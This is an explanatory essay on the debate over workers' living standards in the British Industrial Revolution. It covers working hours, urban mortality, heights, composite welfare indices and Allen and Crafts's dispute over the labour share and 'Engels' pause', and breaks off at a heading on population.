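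Families whose father lived at home but did not earn were the worst off. Their children needed to work around 100 days a year each, even though the mother already worked full-time. Families whose father had died or left did somewhat better, because they no longer had to feed him and had no more children.

Spending on poor relief provides a rough check on the model. Horrell and colleagues calculate that families without a working father, together with the elderly poor, would have required about £2.4 million in relief in 1801 if the children in those families could find only half the work they needed. Actual spending was about £4 million, but this also covered orphans, the disabled and the unemployed. The estimate is therefore plausible, though many different models could produce a figure that fits within that total.

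The favourable result for average families depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that men earned the incomes in Humphries and Weisdorf's yearly series. In the 1800s those incomes would have bought 2.86 baskets, whereas 250 days' work at the going day wage would have bought only 2.24. The second is that everybody who wanted work could find it. In the model, wives work the same number of days in every period, although they lost much of their work when machines replaced hand spinning.

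### Whether families chose to work more

The historian Jan de Vries explains the longer hours more cheerfully, as part of what he calls an "industrious revolution". In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, shops began to offer tea, sugar, tobacco, china, mirrors and cotton clothing. Money became more useful, so families gave up leisure to earn more of it. If this is right, Voth's deduction for lost leisure is misleading, because people who freely gave up their time must have thought the goods were worth more than the leisure.

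The explanation fits the century before 1760 fairly well. The implied working year rose from 207 days in the 1650s to 246 in the 1750s, and yearly incomes rose from 1.75 baskets to 2.34. New kinds of goods also appear in the lists of possessions that officials drew up when people died.

It fits the next half-century less well. Between the 1760s and the 1810s a day's pay gained only about 4 percent in buying power, but the extra days of work helped to raise yearly income by 0.67 baskets. Horrell and colleagues find that the average number of births per family rose by about one between 1760 and 1820. An extra child who survived needed about half a basket, or three quarters of the gain, which left little for china and mirrors. Mokyr's customs figures for tea, sugar and tobacco support this.

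The growth of child labour and poor relief in these decades also suggests that families worked out of need more than a taste for new goods. But need was not the only reason for child labour. Horrell and colleagues note that many children in coal mines and cotton factories had relatively well-paid parents, and that high wages for children tempted such families to send them to work. These parents may have had a choice, though their children probably had little say in it.

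Humphries and Weisdorf leave open whether workers chose the longer year. They suggest that workers may have worked more because they had larger families, fewer ways to live without wages, or less power to bargain with employers. The campaign for a ten-hour day shows that many textile workers wanted shorter hours. It is weaker evidence about why hours rose after 1760, because Voth's figures suggest that manufacturing hours were already long by then.

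## Health, height and measures that combine them with income

Real wages do not measure health. If a labourer left rural Devon for better pay in Manchester around 1840, any wage series would count the move as a gain. But the death rates in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (Davenport, 2020) imply that about 17 percent of children in that part of Devon died before their fifth birthday, compared with about 44 percent in Manchester. If he took his children with him, the family was not clearly better off.

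Most evidence about workers' health comes from death records and height measurements. Some economic historians have also tried to combine health, working hours and income in a single measure, which requires deciding how much income a year of life is worth.

### Deaths in the towns

Life expectancy at birth is the average age at which a group of babies would die if they faced a given period's death rates at every age. Deaths in early childhood greatly lower this average, so a life expectancy of 28 does not mean that adults usually died at 28.

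National life expectancy rose during the early Industrial Revolution. Maw puts it at 25 years in 1721, 41 in 1826 and 40 in 1850. The starting date exaggerates the rise, because 1721 fell in the unhealthiest century since at least 1540. But Gallardo Albarrán (2022), in *Industrialization, health and human welfare*, finds a gain of five years between 1760 and 1800. Most of the eighteenth-century improvement probably came in towns, according to *The transformation of the urban epidemiological regime, 1750-1850*, a research project by Campop at Cambridge. In mid-eighteenth-century London, 300 to 400 of every 1,000 babies died in their first year. By 1850 even Liverpool and Manchester had infant death rates no higher than those of small market towns a century earlier.

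The national improvement stopped around 1820 and did not resume until the 1870s. People were moving into towns throughout these decades, which makes the flat average hard to interpret. By 1851 more than half the population of England and Wales lived in places with at least 2,500 people.

Suppose life expectancy is 42 in the countryside and 30 in towns, and a quarter of the people live in towns. The national average is 39. If the share living in towns rises to half and nothing else changes, the average falls to 36, although no place has become less healthy. If town and country then both gain three years, the average returns to 39, so it shows no overall progress even though every place has become healthier. A family that moved from the country to a town over this period would have lost nine years of life expectancy.

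Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney argued in 1998 that the big towns became deadlier. They estimated that life expectancy in towns of over 100,000 people was 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s, and thought that conditions improved only from the late 1850s. Szreter blamed local politics, arguing that ratepayers in fast-growing towns with weak local government would not spend money on housing, vaccination and other public works.

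Davenport shows that these estimates rested on little evidence. The estimates for the 1830s came entirely from Glasgow's death records. Those for the 1840s came from one calculation for Liverpool, based on a single year of deaths, and one for Manchester, which covered only the most urban parts of the district. The death rate in those parts was 35 per 1,000, compared with 21 in the rest of the district. Later figures for Manchester covered the whole district, so comparing them with the earlier ones made the 1840s look worse than they were. Davenport recalculated life expectancy from seven years of deaths, using the same districts throughout, and found almost no change before 1870.

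| Life expectancy at birth | 1838–44 | 1851–60 | 1861–70 | 1891–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham | 36 | 35 | 35 | 38 |
| Bradford | 38 | 37 | 36 | 44 |
| Bristol | 33 | 35 | 36 | 43 |
| Liverpool | 27 | 27 | 25 | 30 |
| Manchester | 28 | 30 | 29 | 36 |
| Newcastle | 35 | 34 | 34 | 42 |
| Sheffield | 35 | 34 | 33 | 39 |
| Average of the seven | 33 | 33 | 33 | 39 |

This is good evidence against a temporary crisis in the 1840s. It doesn't show whether the towns had already become worse in the 1830s, because no comparable records exist for large English towns before 1838.

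Davenport therefore looked at eight smaller places for which earlier records survive. Between 1825–37 and 1838–44, deaths among children aged one to four rose from an average of 76 per 1,000 to 96. Infant deaths rose much less, by about 11 percent. This does not fit well with Szreter's emphasis on dirt and bad drains, since diarrhoea killed mainly infants. Death rates among young children also rose in places with no industry, such as the farming parish of Morchard Bishop in Devon, where the rate went from 48 to 86. The later figures cover a wider area around each parish, but most of these areas were about as densely populated as the parishes. Death rates among young children rose in the Swedish countryside too, and in Stockholm, which hardly grew in these years.

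Davenport mainly suspects scarlet fever, which seems to have become more lethal in the 1830s and less so after 1870. It probably explains only part of the rise. Scarlet fever caused 7 to 9 percent of deaths at ages one to four in Manchester, Glasgow and Perth around 1840, and 13 to 15 percent in England and Wales in the 1850s and 1860s. Even if it had killed nobody before 1837, shares like these would account for between a third and 70 percent of the increase in the eight places.

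The historian Robert Woods offered two other explanations. Larger towns have more frequent epidemics of diseases such as measles, so children catch them younger, however much the town spends on sanitation. Woods also suggested that some northern towns had high death rates because so many poor Irish immigrants lived there. Liverpool's worst figures, from the late 1840s, support this. Refugees from the Irish famine arrived desperately ill, and many of the survivors left before the 1851 census, so the city's records include the refugees' deaths but omit many of the refugees from its population.

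The factory towns do not stand out as the dirtiest either. Cholera spreads through contaminated water, and *Cholera as a ‘sanitary test’ of British cities, 1831–1866* (Davenport, Satchell and Shaw-Taylor, 2018) treats it as a test of how well a city disposed of its waste. The epidemic of 1849 killed more than 5 in every 1,000 people in Hull, Leeds, Liverpool, Wolverhampton and London, but it was mild in most textile towns and negligible in Birmingham.

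The pessimists are right that industrial towns were terrible places to bring up children. The evidence that these towns were getting worse is much weaker, and the number of people who suffered in them rose mainly because the towns' populations grew.

### What heights can show

Death rates miss people who were hungry or often ill but survived. Adult height can reveal some of this harm. A child uses food to keep warm, to work and to fight off infections, and grows with what is left over, which researchers call net nutrition. Although genes explain most of the difference in height between two individuals, they cannot explain why a country's average height changes within a generation or two. In *Health and Welfare of Women in the United Kingdom, 1785-1920*, Johnson and Nicholas use the heights of women and men born between the 1780s and the 1850s to study how industrialisation affected each sex,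 which is difficult to do with wages because records of women's pay are sparse.

The height of a soldier aged 25 in 1840 reflects conditions from 1815 to the mid-1830s, while he was growing, and is little evidence of conditions in 1840.

Most British height measurements come from the army, the marines and prisons. Blum and McLaughlin (2019) report that studies of such records have found living standards falling in the first half of the nineteenth century, when real wages rose a little even by Feinstein's estimates. Historians disagree about when heights began to fall. Roderick Floud and colleagues, using recruitment registers, thought that average height was still rising among men born as late as the 1820s and declined afterwards. John Komlos used many of the same registers and found a decline in the late eighteenth century. The decline is hard to date partly because recruiters turned away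 short men and changed the minimum height when they needed more soldiers, so historians must estimate how many short men are missing from the registers.

A more serious problem is that British soldiers were volunteers. Suppose that labourers average 165 centimetres and craftsmen 168, and that the army recruits equal numbers of each. Its recruits average 166.5 centimetres. If craftsmen's wages then rise and so few of them enlist that they make up only one recruit in ten, the average falls to 165.3. The rise in wages would look like a decline in health, although nobody in the country had become shorter.

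The economic historians Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz argue that this kind of selection may explain much of the apparent fall in height in industrialising countries. They found the fall mainly in records of people who were not typical of the population, such as volunteers and prisoners. They also proposed a test for selection. Grown men born in the same year should have the same average height whether the army measured them in 1840 or 1845, so if the averages differ, the kind of man who enlisted must have changed. The test can't show the true trend in height.

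Defenders of the height evidence reply that convicts' heights fell as well as soldiers', and that changes in army recruitment cannot explain the fall among convicts. But a good job market keeps men out of both the army and prison, so both samples could be biased in the same way. *Height and health in late eighteenth-century England* (Jaadla, Shaw-Taylor and Davenport, 2021) provides another answer, using an unbiased sample of men in Dorset in 1798–99. The married men, who had finished growing, were about as tall on average as older military recruits.

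This suggests that the military records are a fair guide to Englishmen's heights in the 1790s, but it is not evidence that recruits were still typical in 1840. The Dorset sample also gives the critics some support, because height rose fairly steadily with social status, by about as much as among Englishmen born in the mid-twentieth century. A change in which classes enlisted would therefore have changed the average height of recruits.

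Blum and McLaughlin added the heights and weights of university students to those of recruits and prisoners. They found that inequality in height was largest in Ireland, followed by England, and smaller but still substantial in Scotland. These comparisons measure inequality but can't show whether workers were getting shorter. The evidence for a decline in height is therefore weaker than the evidence for stagnating life expectancy, which after 1837 comes from death registers that cover nearly everyone.

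### Pricing town life

If employers in towns had to pay more because towns were unpleasant and dangerous, the extra pay might show how much workers disliked living there. In 1981 Jeffrey Williamson, Lindert's co-author, tried to measure that extra pay.

Suppose a labourer can earn 12 shillings a week in a village or 15 in a town, where rent and food cost 1s 6d more. If he moves to the town, he puts up with smoke, crowding and disease for the remaining 1s 6d, a tenth of the town wage. Subtracting that amount from town wages gives a real wage that allows for living conditions. Williamson compared towns that differed in how crowded and unhealthy they were, and concluded that the deduction was small compared with the rise in real wages.

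Critics, including the economic historian Sidney Pollard, doubted that wages could show this. The extra pay measures only what it took to attract the last person who moved. If hungry migrants from Ireland would come for almost no extra pay, the premium would be close to zero even if everyone else in the town hated the conditions. The method also assumes that people knew the risks and had a real choice.

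Children bore most of the risk without choosing it. At the death rates for Devon and Manchester, moving to the city meant about 28 more deaths before age five per 100 children. A family with four children would on average lose one more of them, while a wage premium of 1s 6d a week would bring in £3 18s a year. Few parents are likely to have understood this exchange and thought it fair. More likely, they did not know the odds or had no good alternative, so a small premium is poor evidence that the harm was small.

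### Combining income, health, hours and inequality

Gallardo Albarrán and de Jong (2021), in *Optimism or pessimism?*, take a different approach. They ask how much satisfaction an average British worker could expect over a whole life, given the income, life expectancy, working hours and inequality of a particular year. Their method adapts one that the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow devised to compare countries:

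U = e × (ū + log c + v(l) − σ²/2)

Here e is life expectancy at birth, c is average consumption, v(l) is the value of leisure, and σ² measures inequality in consumption. The constant ū sets the value of being alive at all. In *Growth or stagnation?*, Gallardo-Albarrán and García-Gómez (2021) apply the method, without its leisure term, to the Spanish mill town of Alcoy and explain how the parts fit together.

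The logarithm means that an extra shilling adds more to a poor person's satisfaction than to a rich person's. If one worker has 10 shillings and another has 40, their average is 25, but their average satisfaction is the same as if each had 20. Inequality therefore does as much harm as a 20 percent cut in average income, and the last term in the formula subtracts this loss.

U has no natural unit, so the next step is to express the change between two years as a change in consumption. For an early year 0 and a later year 1, the question is by what factor W one could divide consumption in year 1 before the person was no better off than in year 0:

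log W = (e₁ − e₀)/e₁ × V₀ + log(c₁/c₀) + v(l₁) − v(l₀) − (σ₁² − σ₀²)/2

V₀, the value of a year of life, is everything inside the brackets of the first formula in year 0. If V₀ is 2, living one percent longer is worth about as much as consuming two percent more.

Life expectancy rose by five years between 1760 and 1800, from about 35 to about 40. If V₀ is 2, the health term for this period is 5/40 × 2 = 0.25. Since e^0.25 is 1.28, the longer life alone was worth as much as a 28 percent rise in consumption.

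Gallardo Albarrán and de Jong find that welfare fell by about 0.3 percent a year between 1760 and 1800. Real wages fell at almost the same rate. Gains in life expectancy made up for that loss, but steep rises in working time and inequality left people worse off. After 1800, working time and inequality stopped rising, wages grew, and welfare rose by almost 0.7 percent a year. By 1850 welfare was only 22 percent higher than in 1760, which they conclude does not support an optimistic view.

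AIER, an American free-market research institute, draws a much more optimistic conclusion from the same study. It reports that welfare rose 39 percent between 1800 and 1850, against 32 percent for output per head. The 39 percent rise is equivalent to 0.66 percent a year, which matches the study's results. The figure also implies that welfare fell 12 percent between 1760 and 1800, so part of the later rise was a recovery. The year 1800 is also a poor starting point because it fell in the middle of the wartime inflation.

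AIER's article also objects, reasonably, to counting inequality alongside wages, because the wages are already those of people near the bottom. Differences among workers matter when describing a typical worker's life, but a landlord's growing fortune does not reduce what the worker consumes. Leaving inequality out would make the measured fall in welfare before 1800 smaller.

The choice of wage series matters even more. In the series Allen prefers, real wages rose from 1760 to 1800 instead of falling. If that series replaced the one in the composite and nothing else changed, the composite would show welfare rising by about 0.4 percent a year before 1800. Allen's wages rose by only about 19 percent from 1800 to 1850, so most of the composite's strong recovery in those years would disappear. The composite can't settle the dispute about wages because it depends on the same disputed figures.

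### What a year of life and an hour of leisure are worth

Economists usually estimate the value of life from the extra pay that modern workers demand for dangerous jobs. This method relies on the same idea as Williamson's and has the same weaknesses. Applying it to 1760 also means guessing what poorer people would have paid for a longer life. The value of an hour of leisure is uncertain too.

A simplified calculation for 1760 to 1800 shows how much these choices matter. It uses figures close to those in the study, with real wages falling 0.3 percent a year, life expectancy rising from 35 to 40 years, and working time rising from 2,500 to 3,200 hours a year. It leaves out inequality, and the values it places on life and leisure are invented.

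| Value of living 1 percent longer | Lost leisure worth nothing | Lost hour worth half an hour's pay | Lost hour worth a full hour's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent more consumption | about 0 | −10% | −21% |
| 2 percent more consumption | +14% | +1% | −11% |
| 3 percent more consumption | +29% | +15% | +1% |

Depending on how the measure is built, the same forty years can look like a loss of a fifth or a gain of more than a quarter. These choices matter less for the half-century after 1800, because neither life expectancy nor working hours changed much.

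The starting date also affects the result. Gallardo Albarrán (2016), in *A composite perspective on British living standards during the Industrial Revolution*, began in 1781 and found that welfare rose first because of better health and then, from the 1810s, because of higher wages, with no split between a bad early period and a good later one. Starting in 1781 probably misses much of the increase in working time, which seems to have come earlier.

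Researchers must also decide from what age to measure life expectancy. When Gallardo-Albarrán and García-Gómez measured it from age 15 instead of from birth, more than half of Alcoy's welfare gain between 1860 and 1910 disappeared, because much of the improvement was in child survival. The choice matters for England too, where infant deaths fell sharply in the late eighteenth century. Counting from birth seems right for judging how good a life people could expect, but a worker who had already reached 15 gained much less from the fall in infant deaths. In *Capital, Productivity, and Human Welfare Since 1870*, Gallardo-Albarrán prefers measures of this kind because they make such trade-offs explicit, but acknowledges that historians have not agreed on an approach and that different indices show different trends.

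## Whether wages fell behind output

Allen's case for "Engels' pause" rests on two comparisons. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose 46 percent and real wages rose 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90 percent and real wages rose 123 percent.

The first comparison starts in 1780, but in Allen's data wages fell behind only after 1800. From 1760 to 1800 output per worker grew by 0.26 percent a year, more slowly than real wages. From 1800 to 1830 it grew by 0.63 percent a year while real wages stayed flat. Output per worker then grew by 1.12 percent a year until 1860, and wages fell further behind, mainly in the 1830s.

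### How Allen estimated the share of profits

If wages fell behind output, someone else may have received the difference. Nobody recorded the country's total profits, so Allen calculates them by subtracting wages and landlords' income from national output, all in 1850s prices. He multiplies average earnings by the number of people at work to get total wages, and average rent per acre by the area of cultivated land to get the landlords' income. Profits calculated this way include house rents and whatever business owners earned for their skill at running a firm.

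Estimates of profits depend heavily on the wage series, because profits are calculated as what remains of national output after wages and rents. Suppose output is £400 million, rents are £70 million, and five million workers earn £44 each. Workers then get £220 million, or 55 percent of output, and profits are £110 million, or 27.5 percent. If workers in fact earned £48 each, their share was 60 percent and profits were only £90 million. Underestimating wages by about 8 percent would therefore overstate profits by 22 percent.

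By this calculation, the labour share fell from 55.8 percent in the 1790s to 49.0 percent in the 1830s and 44.4 percent in the 1850s. The profit share in the same decades rose from 25.9 percent to 38.5 percent and then 47.1 percent. Allen also divides profits by the value of the capital stock and finds that the rate of profit rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth.

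Business records give some support for a rise in the rate of profit. Cotton firms made 9 to 13 percent on their capital in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, and wool and worsted firms made 12 to 16 percent in the 1850s. These ranges overlap. Allen raises the 16 percent to over 20 only by arguing that half of the wool firms' capital was credit to customers, so their buildings and machines must have earned more than the average.

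### Crafts's revision

Crafts reworked the comparison in 2020 and found that its best-known number, 46 percent growth in output per worker, is a mistake. The sources Allen cites for output per worker imply growth of 0.38 percent a year from 1780 to 1830 and 1.45 percent a year in the 1830s, or 39 percent in total. The 12 percent figure for wage growth is Feinstein's estimate, while Allen's own is 18 percent.

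Crafts then used annual estimates of national output that the economic historian Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published in 2015. He kept Feinstein's money earnings and Allen's cost-of-living index, so his results do not depend on a more optimistic wage series. In the table, 1770 is 100. The last column gives the *real product wage*, those money earnings divided by the prices of everything the economy produced.

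| Year | Real wage | Output per worker | Real product wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1800 | 109.3 | 113.8 | 104.2 |
| 1820 | 111.6 | 115.9 | 112.2 |
| 1830 | 114.3 | 124.7 | 124.3 |
| 1840 | 127.1 | 143.9 | 139.8 |
| 1850 | 148.9 | 154.3 | 165.3 |
| 1860 | 154.7 | 164.1 | 167.1 |

Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose 43.9 percent and workers' real earnings rose 27.1 percent. Over the sixty years from 1780, Allen's headline figures imply that output per worker rose 30 percent relative to real wages (1.46 ÷ 1.12), while Crafts's series imply a rise of only about 15 percent.

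The timing of the gap changes too. By 1820, after half a century of industrialisation, output per worker had risen by only 15.9 percent and real wages by 11.6 percent, so there was little growth to share. The gap widened in the 1820s and 1830s, then narrowed quickly in the 1840s, when real wages rose by 17 percent and output per worker by 7 percent.

### Why the choice of prices matters

In the formula for the labour share, w stands for money earnings per worker, L for the number of workers, p for the price of output and Y for its quantity:

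labour share = (w × L) ÷ (p × Y) = (w ÷ p) ÷ (Y ÷ L)

The term w ÷ p is the real product wage, and Y ÷ L is output per worker. Here p must be the price of output, not the prices workers paid for bread and rent, which are used to measure their standard of living.

Suppose ten workers make £500 worth of cloth a year and earn £300 between them. A machine then doubles the amount of cloth they make, the price of cloth halves, and their pay stays the same. The cloth still sells for £500, so the workers still get 60 percent of the revenue and the owners still get £200. If the workers spend all their pay on bread, and the price of bread hasn't changed, their real wage is the same as before while output per worker has doubled. Dividing the real wage by output per worker would wrongly suggest that the labour share had halved to 30 percent. The gain went to people who buy cloth, some of whom may live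 abroad.

Something similar happened in Britain, on a smaller scale. Cotton cloth and other exports became much cheaper. Crafts cites an index of export prices relative to import prices that fell from 196 in 1801 to 109 in 1840, so a given quantity of British exports bought 44 percent fewer imports. The goods workers bought did not fall in price as fast as the goods they made.

Crafts starts from a labour share of 55.8 percent in 1800, which he takes from Allen, and applies the formula to the table above:

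55.8 × (139.8 ÷ 104.2) ÷ (143.9 ÷ 113.8) = 59.2 percent in 1840

Putting the real wage in place of the real product wage gives a different answer:

55.8 × (127.1 ÷ 109.3) ÷ (143.9 ÷ 113.8) = 51.3 percent in 1840

The second figure is a new calculation from Crafts's tables; he did not publish it. Both calculations use the same money earnings and output, yet the labour share rises by 3.4 points in one and falls by 4.5 in the other. Allen estimated a fall of 6.8 points from the 1790s to the 1830s. Most of that fall therefore comes from dividing wages by the cost of living. Allen had little choice in 2009, because the annual price index for output did not yet exist.

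The figure of 51.3 percent is still meaningful. Federico, Nuvolari and Vasta (2021), in *Inequality in Pre-Industrial Europe (1260–1850)*, distinguish the nominal labour share (workers' share of all money income) from the real labour share (their share of the population's total purchasing power). If bread becomes more expensive relative to other goods, workers lose purchasing power even when the division of money income stays the same. Richer people spent a smaller share of their income on bread, so inequality in what people could buy may well have grown. This would not by itself show that employers kept a larger share of the proceeds.

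### Estimates in the money of the time

Allen anticipated the objection about prices and ran a check that avoids it. He took the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's estimates of national income in each year's prices and replaced their wage figures with Feinstein's. The labour share still fell, from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. Allen concludes that the shift against workers is "not simply due to relative price movements". His check is the best available reply to Crafts, whose paper does not discuss it.

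The check depends on how much income property owners had in 1801. Deane and Cole estimated this from tax returns, with an allowance for evasion that Clark thinks was too small. If property incomes were a fifth higher than Deane and Cole estimated, the labour share in 1801 was already about 45 percent and the fall disappears. Allen replies that estimates of national income made at the time ranged from £204 million to £243 million, close to Deane and Cole's £232 million. Even the highest of these would lower the labour share in 1801 only to about 48 percent, which leaves roughly half of the fall.

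Crafts's figures also have weaknesses. Federico and colleagues note that Broadberry's series for output in current money is calculated by multiplying estimated quantities by a price index, rather than from records of income. Any error in that index therefore carries over into Crafts's labour share. Crafts's labour share also rises from 59.2 percent in 1840 to 65.3 percent in 1850, then falls to 60.2 percent in 1860. Real changes that large within twenty years seem unlikely, so a rise of 3.4 points over forty years could easily be noise.

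Other evidence in money terms favours Crafts. In the nineteenth century several writers drew up social tables, which list the number of families in each class of society and their average income. Crafts reports that Allen himself used two of these tables in a study published in 2019 and found a labour share of 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846. The tables are partly guesswork, and calculating labour's share from them means deciding how much of a shopkeeper's income was pay for work and how much profit. But the calculation needs no price index, and it shows no fall in labour's share over the decades of the pause.

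The economist Robin Matthews and colleagues also made a fairly direct estimate for 1856. They put wages at 43.5 percent of national income, salaries at 6.9 percent, and the earnings of the self-employed from their own work at 7.4 percent, for a total labour share of 57.8 percent. Allen quotes these numbers in an appendix, but his calculated series gives a share of only 44.4 percent for the 1850s. He calibrates his growth model with a labour share of 68 percent in 1770 and 58 percent in 1860, which he says were typical of those years. It is hard to see how both 58 and 44.4 percent can be right for about the same date.

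### Other estimates of the labour share

The labour share rises in Clark's estimates, partly because his wage series grows faster and partly because he thinks output grew slowly. According to Allen, Clark estimated that output per person grew by 29 percent between 1760 and 1860, compared with 73 percent in Crafts's earlier work. Allen objects that Clark's figure would mean that all the productivity growth of the Industrial Revolution came from textiles, although studies have also found productivity growth in iron, canals, shipping and farming. The objection is strong, and it makes the rise in Clark's labour share look too steep.

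Federico and colleagues built a new series of the labour share in England from 1260 to 1850. They divided workers into six groups by sex, skill and type of contract, and multiplied each group's wage by the number of people in it and the days they worked. Neither Allen nor Crafts allows for changes in working days. Federico and colleagues found that the labour share fell through most of the eighteenth century, reached the lowest point of the entire series around 1798, and recovered to 46.5 percent by about 1838. Their series rises and falls much as Crafts's does, but its level is much lower.

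The recovery is notable because they measure wages against a very cheap basket of oats, beans and a little meat and butter. Grain prices rose more than the general price level until the early 1810s and fell slightly less afterwards, so this choice makes workers look worse off. On the other hand, their wages come from Clark. When they used Allen's wages instead, the two results had a correlation of 0.97, but that correlation covers six centuries, so it is weak evidence about a period of four decades.

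| Estimate of the labour share | Around 1800 | Around 1840 |
|---|---|---|
| Allen, in 1850s prices | 55.8% (1790s) | 49.0% (1830s) |
| Allen, in current prices | 50% (1801) | 45% (1841) |
| Allen's later study of social tables | 56.6% (1798) | 56.6% (1846) |
| Crafts | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| Clark | 57.7% | 64.5% |
| Federico and colleagues, real share | about 39% (1798) | 46.5% (1838) |

A large fall in the labour share after 1800 now looks unlikely. A fall of a few percentage points remains possible, mainly because of Allen's check in current prices. Crafts kept his conclusions in the version he published in *Oxford Economic Papers* in 2022.

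Kushnarev (2026) goes further than Crafts, arguing in *Labour Market Concentration Since the British Industrial Revolution* that the labour share has grown since 1750, with a sharp drop between 1845 and 1865. If so, workers' share was falling just when Allen thinks they began to catch up. The paper is a master's dissertation, mainly about the size and turnover of firms, and it calculates the labour share using the yearly wages in *Unreal wages?*. Those wages imply an average labour share of about 70 percent over the centuries before 1850, which Federico and colleagues find somewhat implausible.

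The long-run rise that Kushnarev finds in the labour share also depends on the data used. In the dissertation, the share rises by more than 25 percentage points between 1750 and 2016, to 75 percent. An earlier blog post by Kushnarev with the same title used a public series that rises from around 60 percent in the mid-eighteenth century to about 70 percent in the 2000s, and warned that such figures depend on how statisticians treat the self-employed. Neither version is strong evidence about the decades before 1840.

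### What the owners of capital gained

Nearly everyone agrees that the share of profits rose. In Crafts's figures, it rose from 17.2 percent of national income in 1770 to 31.3 percent in 1860. The labour share hardly changed, going from 61.0 to 60.2 percent, but the share of land rents fell from 21.8 to 8.5 percent. Crafts calls this a redistribution between "vieux riche and nouveau riche", or old money and new. Allen found the same shift from landlords to capital in his study of the social tables. Between 1798 and 1846, capital's share rose by 7.8 percentage points and landlords' share fell by the same amount.

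The fall in landlords' share is the least disputed part of the evidence. Allen, Clark and the social tables all put the share at about 18 percent around 1800 and between 10 and 13 percent in the 1840s or shortly before. Landlords' income still rose, because total output grew faster than their share fell. On Crafts's growth rates, output was about four and a half times as large in 1860 as in 1770, so the landlords' 8.5 percent in 1860 was worth roughly three quarters more than their 21.8 percent in 1770.

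Comparing only 1770 and 1860 hides a period when workers did lose to capital. Between 1770 and 1800 the share of profits rose by 8.7 points, of which 5.2 came from labour and 3.5 from land. Labour then recovered most of its loss by 1830. Crafts therefore suggests that if "Engels' pause" means a fall in the labour share, it happened in the late eighteenth century, before steam power had much effect on the economy. Federico and colleagues estimate that the labour share was lowest around 1798, which is consistent with his dating.

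### How far workers' purchasing power lagged

Even so, what workers could buy lagged behind what they produced. If real wages had kept pace with output per worker from 1770, earnings in 1840 would have bought 13 percent more. A labourer on 12 shillings a week would have needed about 13s 7d to keep pace. On Crafts's figures, roughly a quarter of this shortfall came from a slight fall in labour's share of income, and the rest came about because the goods workers bought rose in price relative to the goods the economy produced.

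Longer working hours may have made the lag look bigger than it was. Allen acknowledges that part of the rise in output per worker may reflect harder or longer work, which his data do not separate out. If people worked more days and Feinstein's earnings series does not fully include the extra pay, yearly earnings grew faster than the series suggests. Voth's court records imply that most of the increase in hours came before 1800, so longer hours could explain some of the lag in the eighteenth century but almost none of it afterwards. The yearly contracts in *Unreal wages?*, however, imply about 6 percent more working days between the 1800s and the 1830s. Crafts's estimate of output per worker grew about 9 percent more than real wages between 1800 and 1840, so extra days on that scale could account for up to two thirds of the later lag.

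## Why wages rose so slowly before the 1840s

Several economists of the time expected wages to stay flat however much industry grew, but for different reasons. As Allen recounts, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo thought that any rise in incomes would speed up population growth until wages fell back to subsistence. Karl Marx thought that labour-saving machines would hold down the demand for workers. Historians still argue about population and machinery, as well as how fast technology improved and how much war, bad harvests and tariffs raised food prices.

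On Crafts's figures, real wages rose by only about 0.34 percent a year between 1770 and 1840, and they also fell behind output per worker. Anything that slowed wages and output per worker equally can explain the slow growth in wages, but not why they fell behind.

### Scarce capital

Allen argues that the new technology made capital scarce. If an invention lets each worker do the work of two, the effect on production is much like doubling the workforce. The economy then needs more mills, machines, houses and roads to make full use of the invention. Until people have built them, capital earns high profits and wages stay flat. But the owners of capital invest part of their profits, so after some decades there is enough capital for the new methods, and wages begin to rise in line with output.

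Four equations make up the core of the model:

Y = f(A × L, K, T)

K₁ = K₀ + I − 0.024 × K₀

I = 0.138 × R + 0.196 × P

w = φ × Y ÷ L

In the first equation, output Y depends on workers L, capital K and land T. A measures how much one worker can do, so A × L is the effective workforce. In the second, the capital stock grows by each year's investment I and loses 2.4 percent to wear. In the third, investment comes from the savings of landlords and capitalists. Allen assumes they did all the saving because surviving household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing. He estimates that they saved about 14 percent of rents R and 20 percent of profits P. In the last equation, the average wage w is the labour share φ multiplied by output per worker, so in this model wages can fall behind output per worker only if the labour share falls.

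Whether labour's share of income falls depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily an economy can use labour in place of capital when capital becomes expensive. Leaving land aside, suppose capital grows 2 percent less than the effective workforce. If the elasticity is 1, the return on capital rises by 2 percent relative to the pay for a unit of effective labour, so the division of income does not change. Allen puts the elasticity in 1810 at only about 0.2. At that value, the relative return rises by about 10 percent, and capital's income rises by about 8 percent relative to labour's.

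He gives two reasons why the elasticity was so low. First, much investment went into housing and other basic needs of growing towns, and builders already provided so little for each new worker that they could hardly have provided less. Second, most industries had little choice of technique. English weavers of the 1760s, for example, earned much more than Indian weavers but used much the same kind of loom.

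Allen chose the model's constants so that it reproduced his estimates of how income was divided in 1770 and 1860. Between those years, labour's share fell by ten percentage points and capital's rose from 10 to 32 percent. He then adjusted A until output matched the historical record. He estimated that A grew by 0.4 percent a year until 1801, 1.3 percent from then until 1830 and 1.4 percent for most of the rest of the century.

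With these constants, simulated wages stay nearly flat and then start rising quickly at about the time actual wages did, and the rate of profit doubles between 1800 and 1840. The model also matches the data fairly well after 1860, although Allen had not fitted it to the division of income in those years. He then reran the model with different historical conditions to see which ones mattered. When he kept productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, output per worker did not grow and inequality did not change. When he removed population growth instead, wages rose almost as fast as output, because savings no longer had to equip a growing workforce. He does not think population growth was enough to cause the pause by itself, since Britain's population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages rose strongly.

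Allen prefers this model to one by the economist W. Arthur Lewis, in which surplus farm labourers keep industrial wages down until industry has absorbed them all. Lewis had in mind poor countries where 75 to 80 percent of people worked in farming. In Britain in 1801 only 36 percent did, and the poor law, which gave relief to labourers in their home parishes, encouraged them to stay in the countryside.

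The model's good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Allen calibrated it to a ten-point fall in the labour share. It was bound to produce such a fall by 1860, so only the timing in between tests the model. The low elasticity comes from the same calculation. Allen also reports that the model works almost as well when he recalibrates it to Clark's much more optimistic wages, so its fit cannot help to choose between the two wage series.

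### Population

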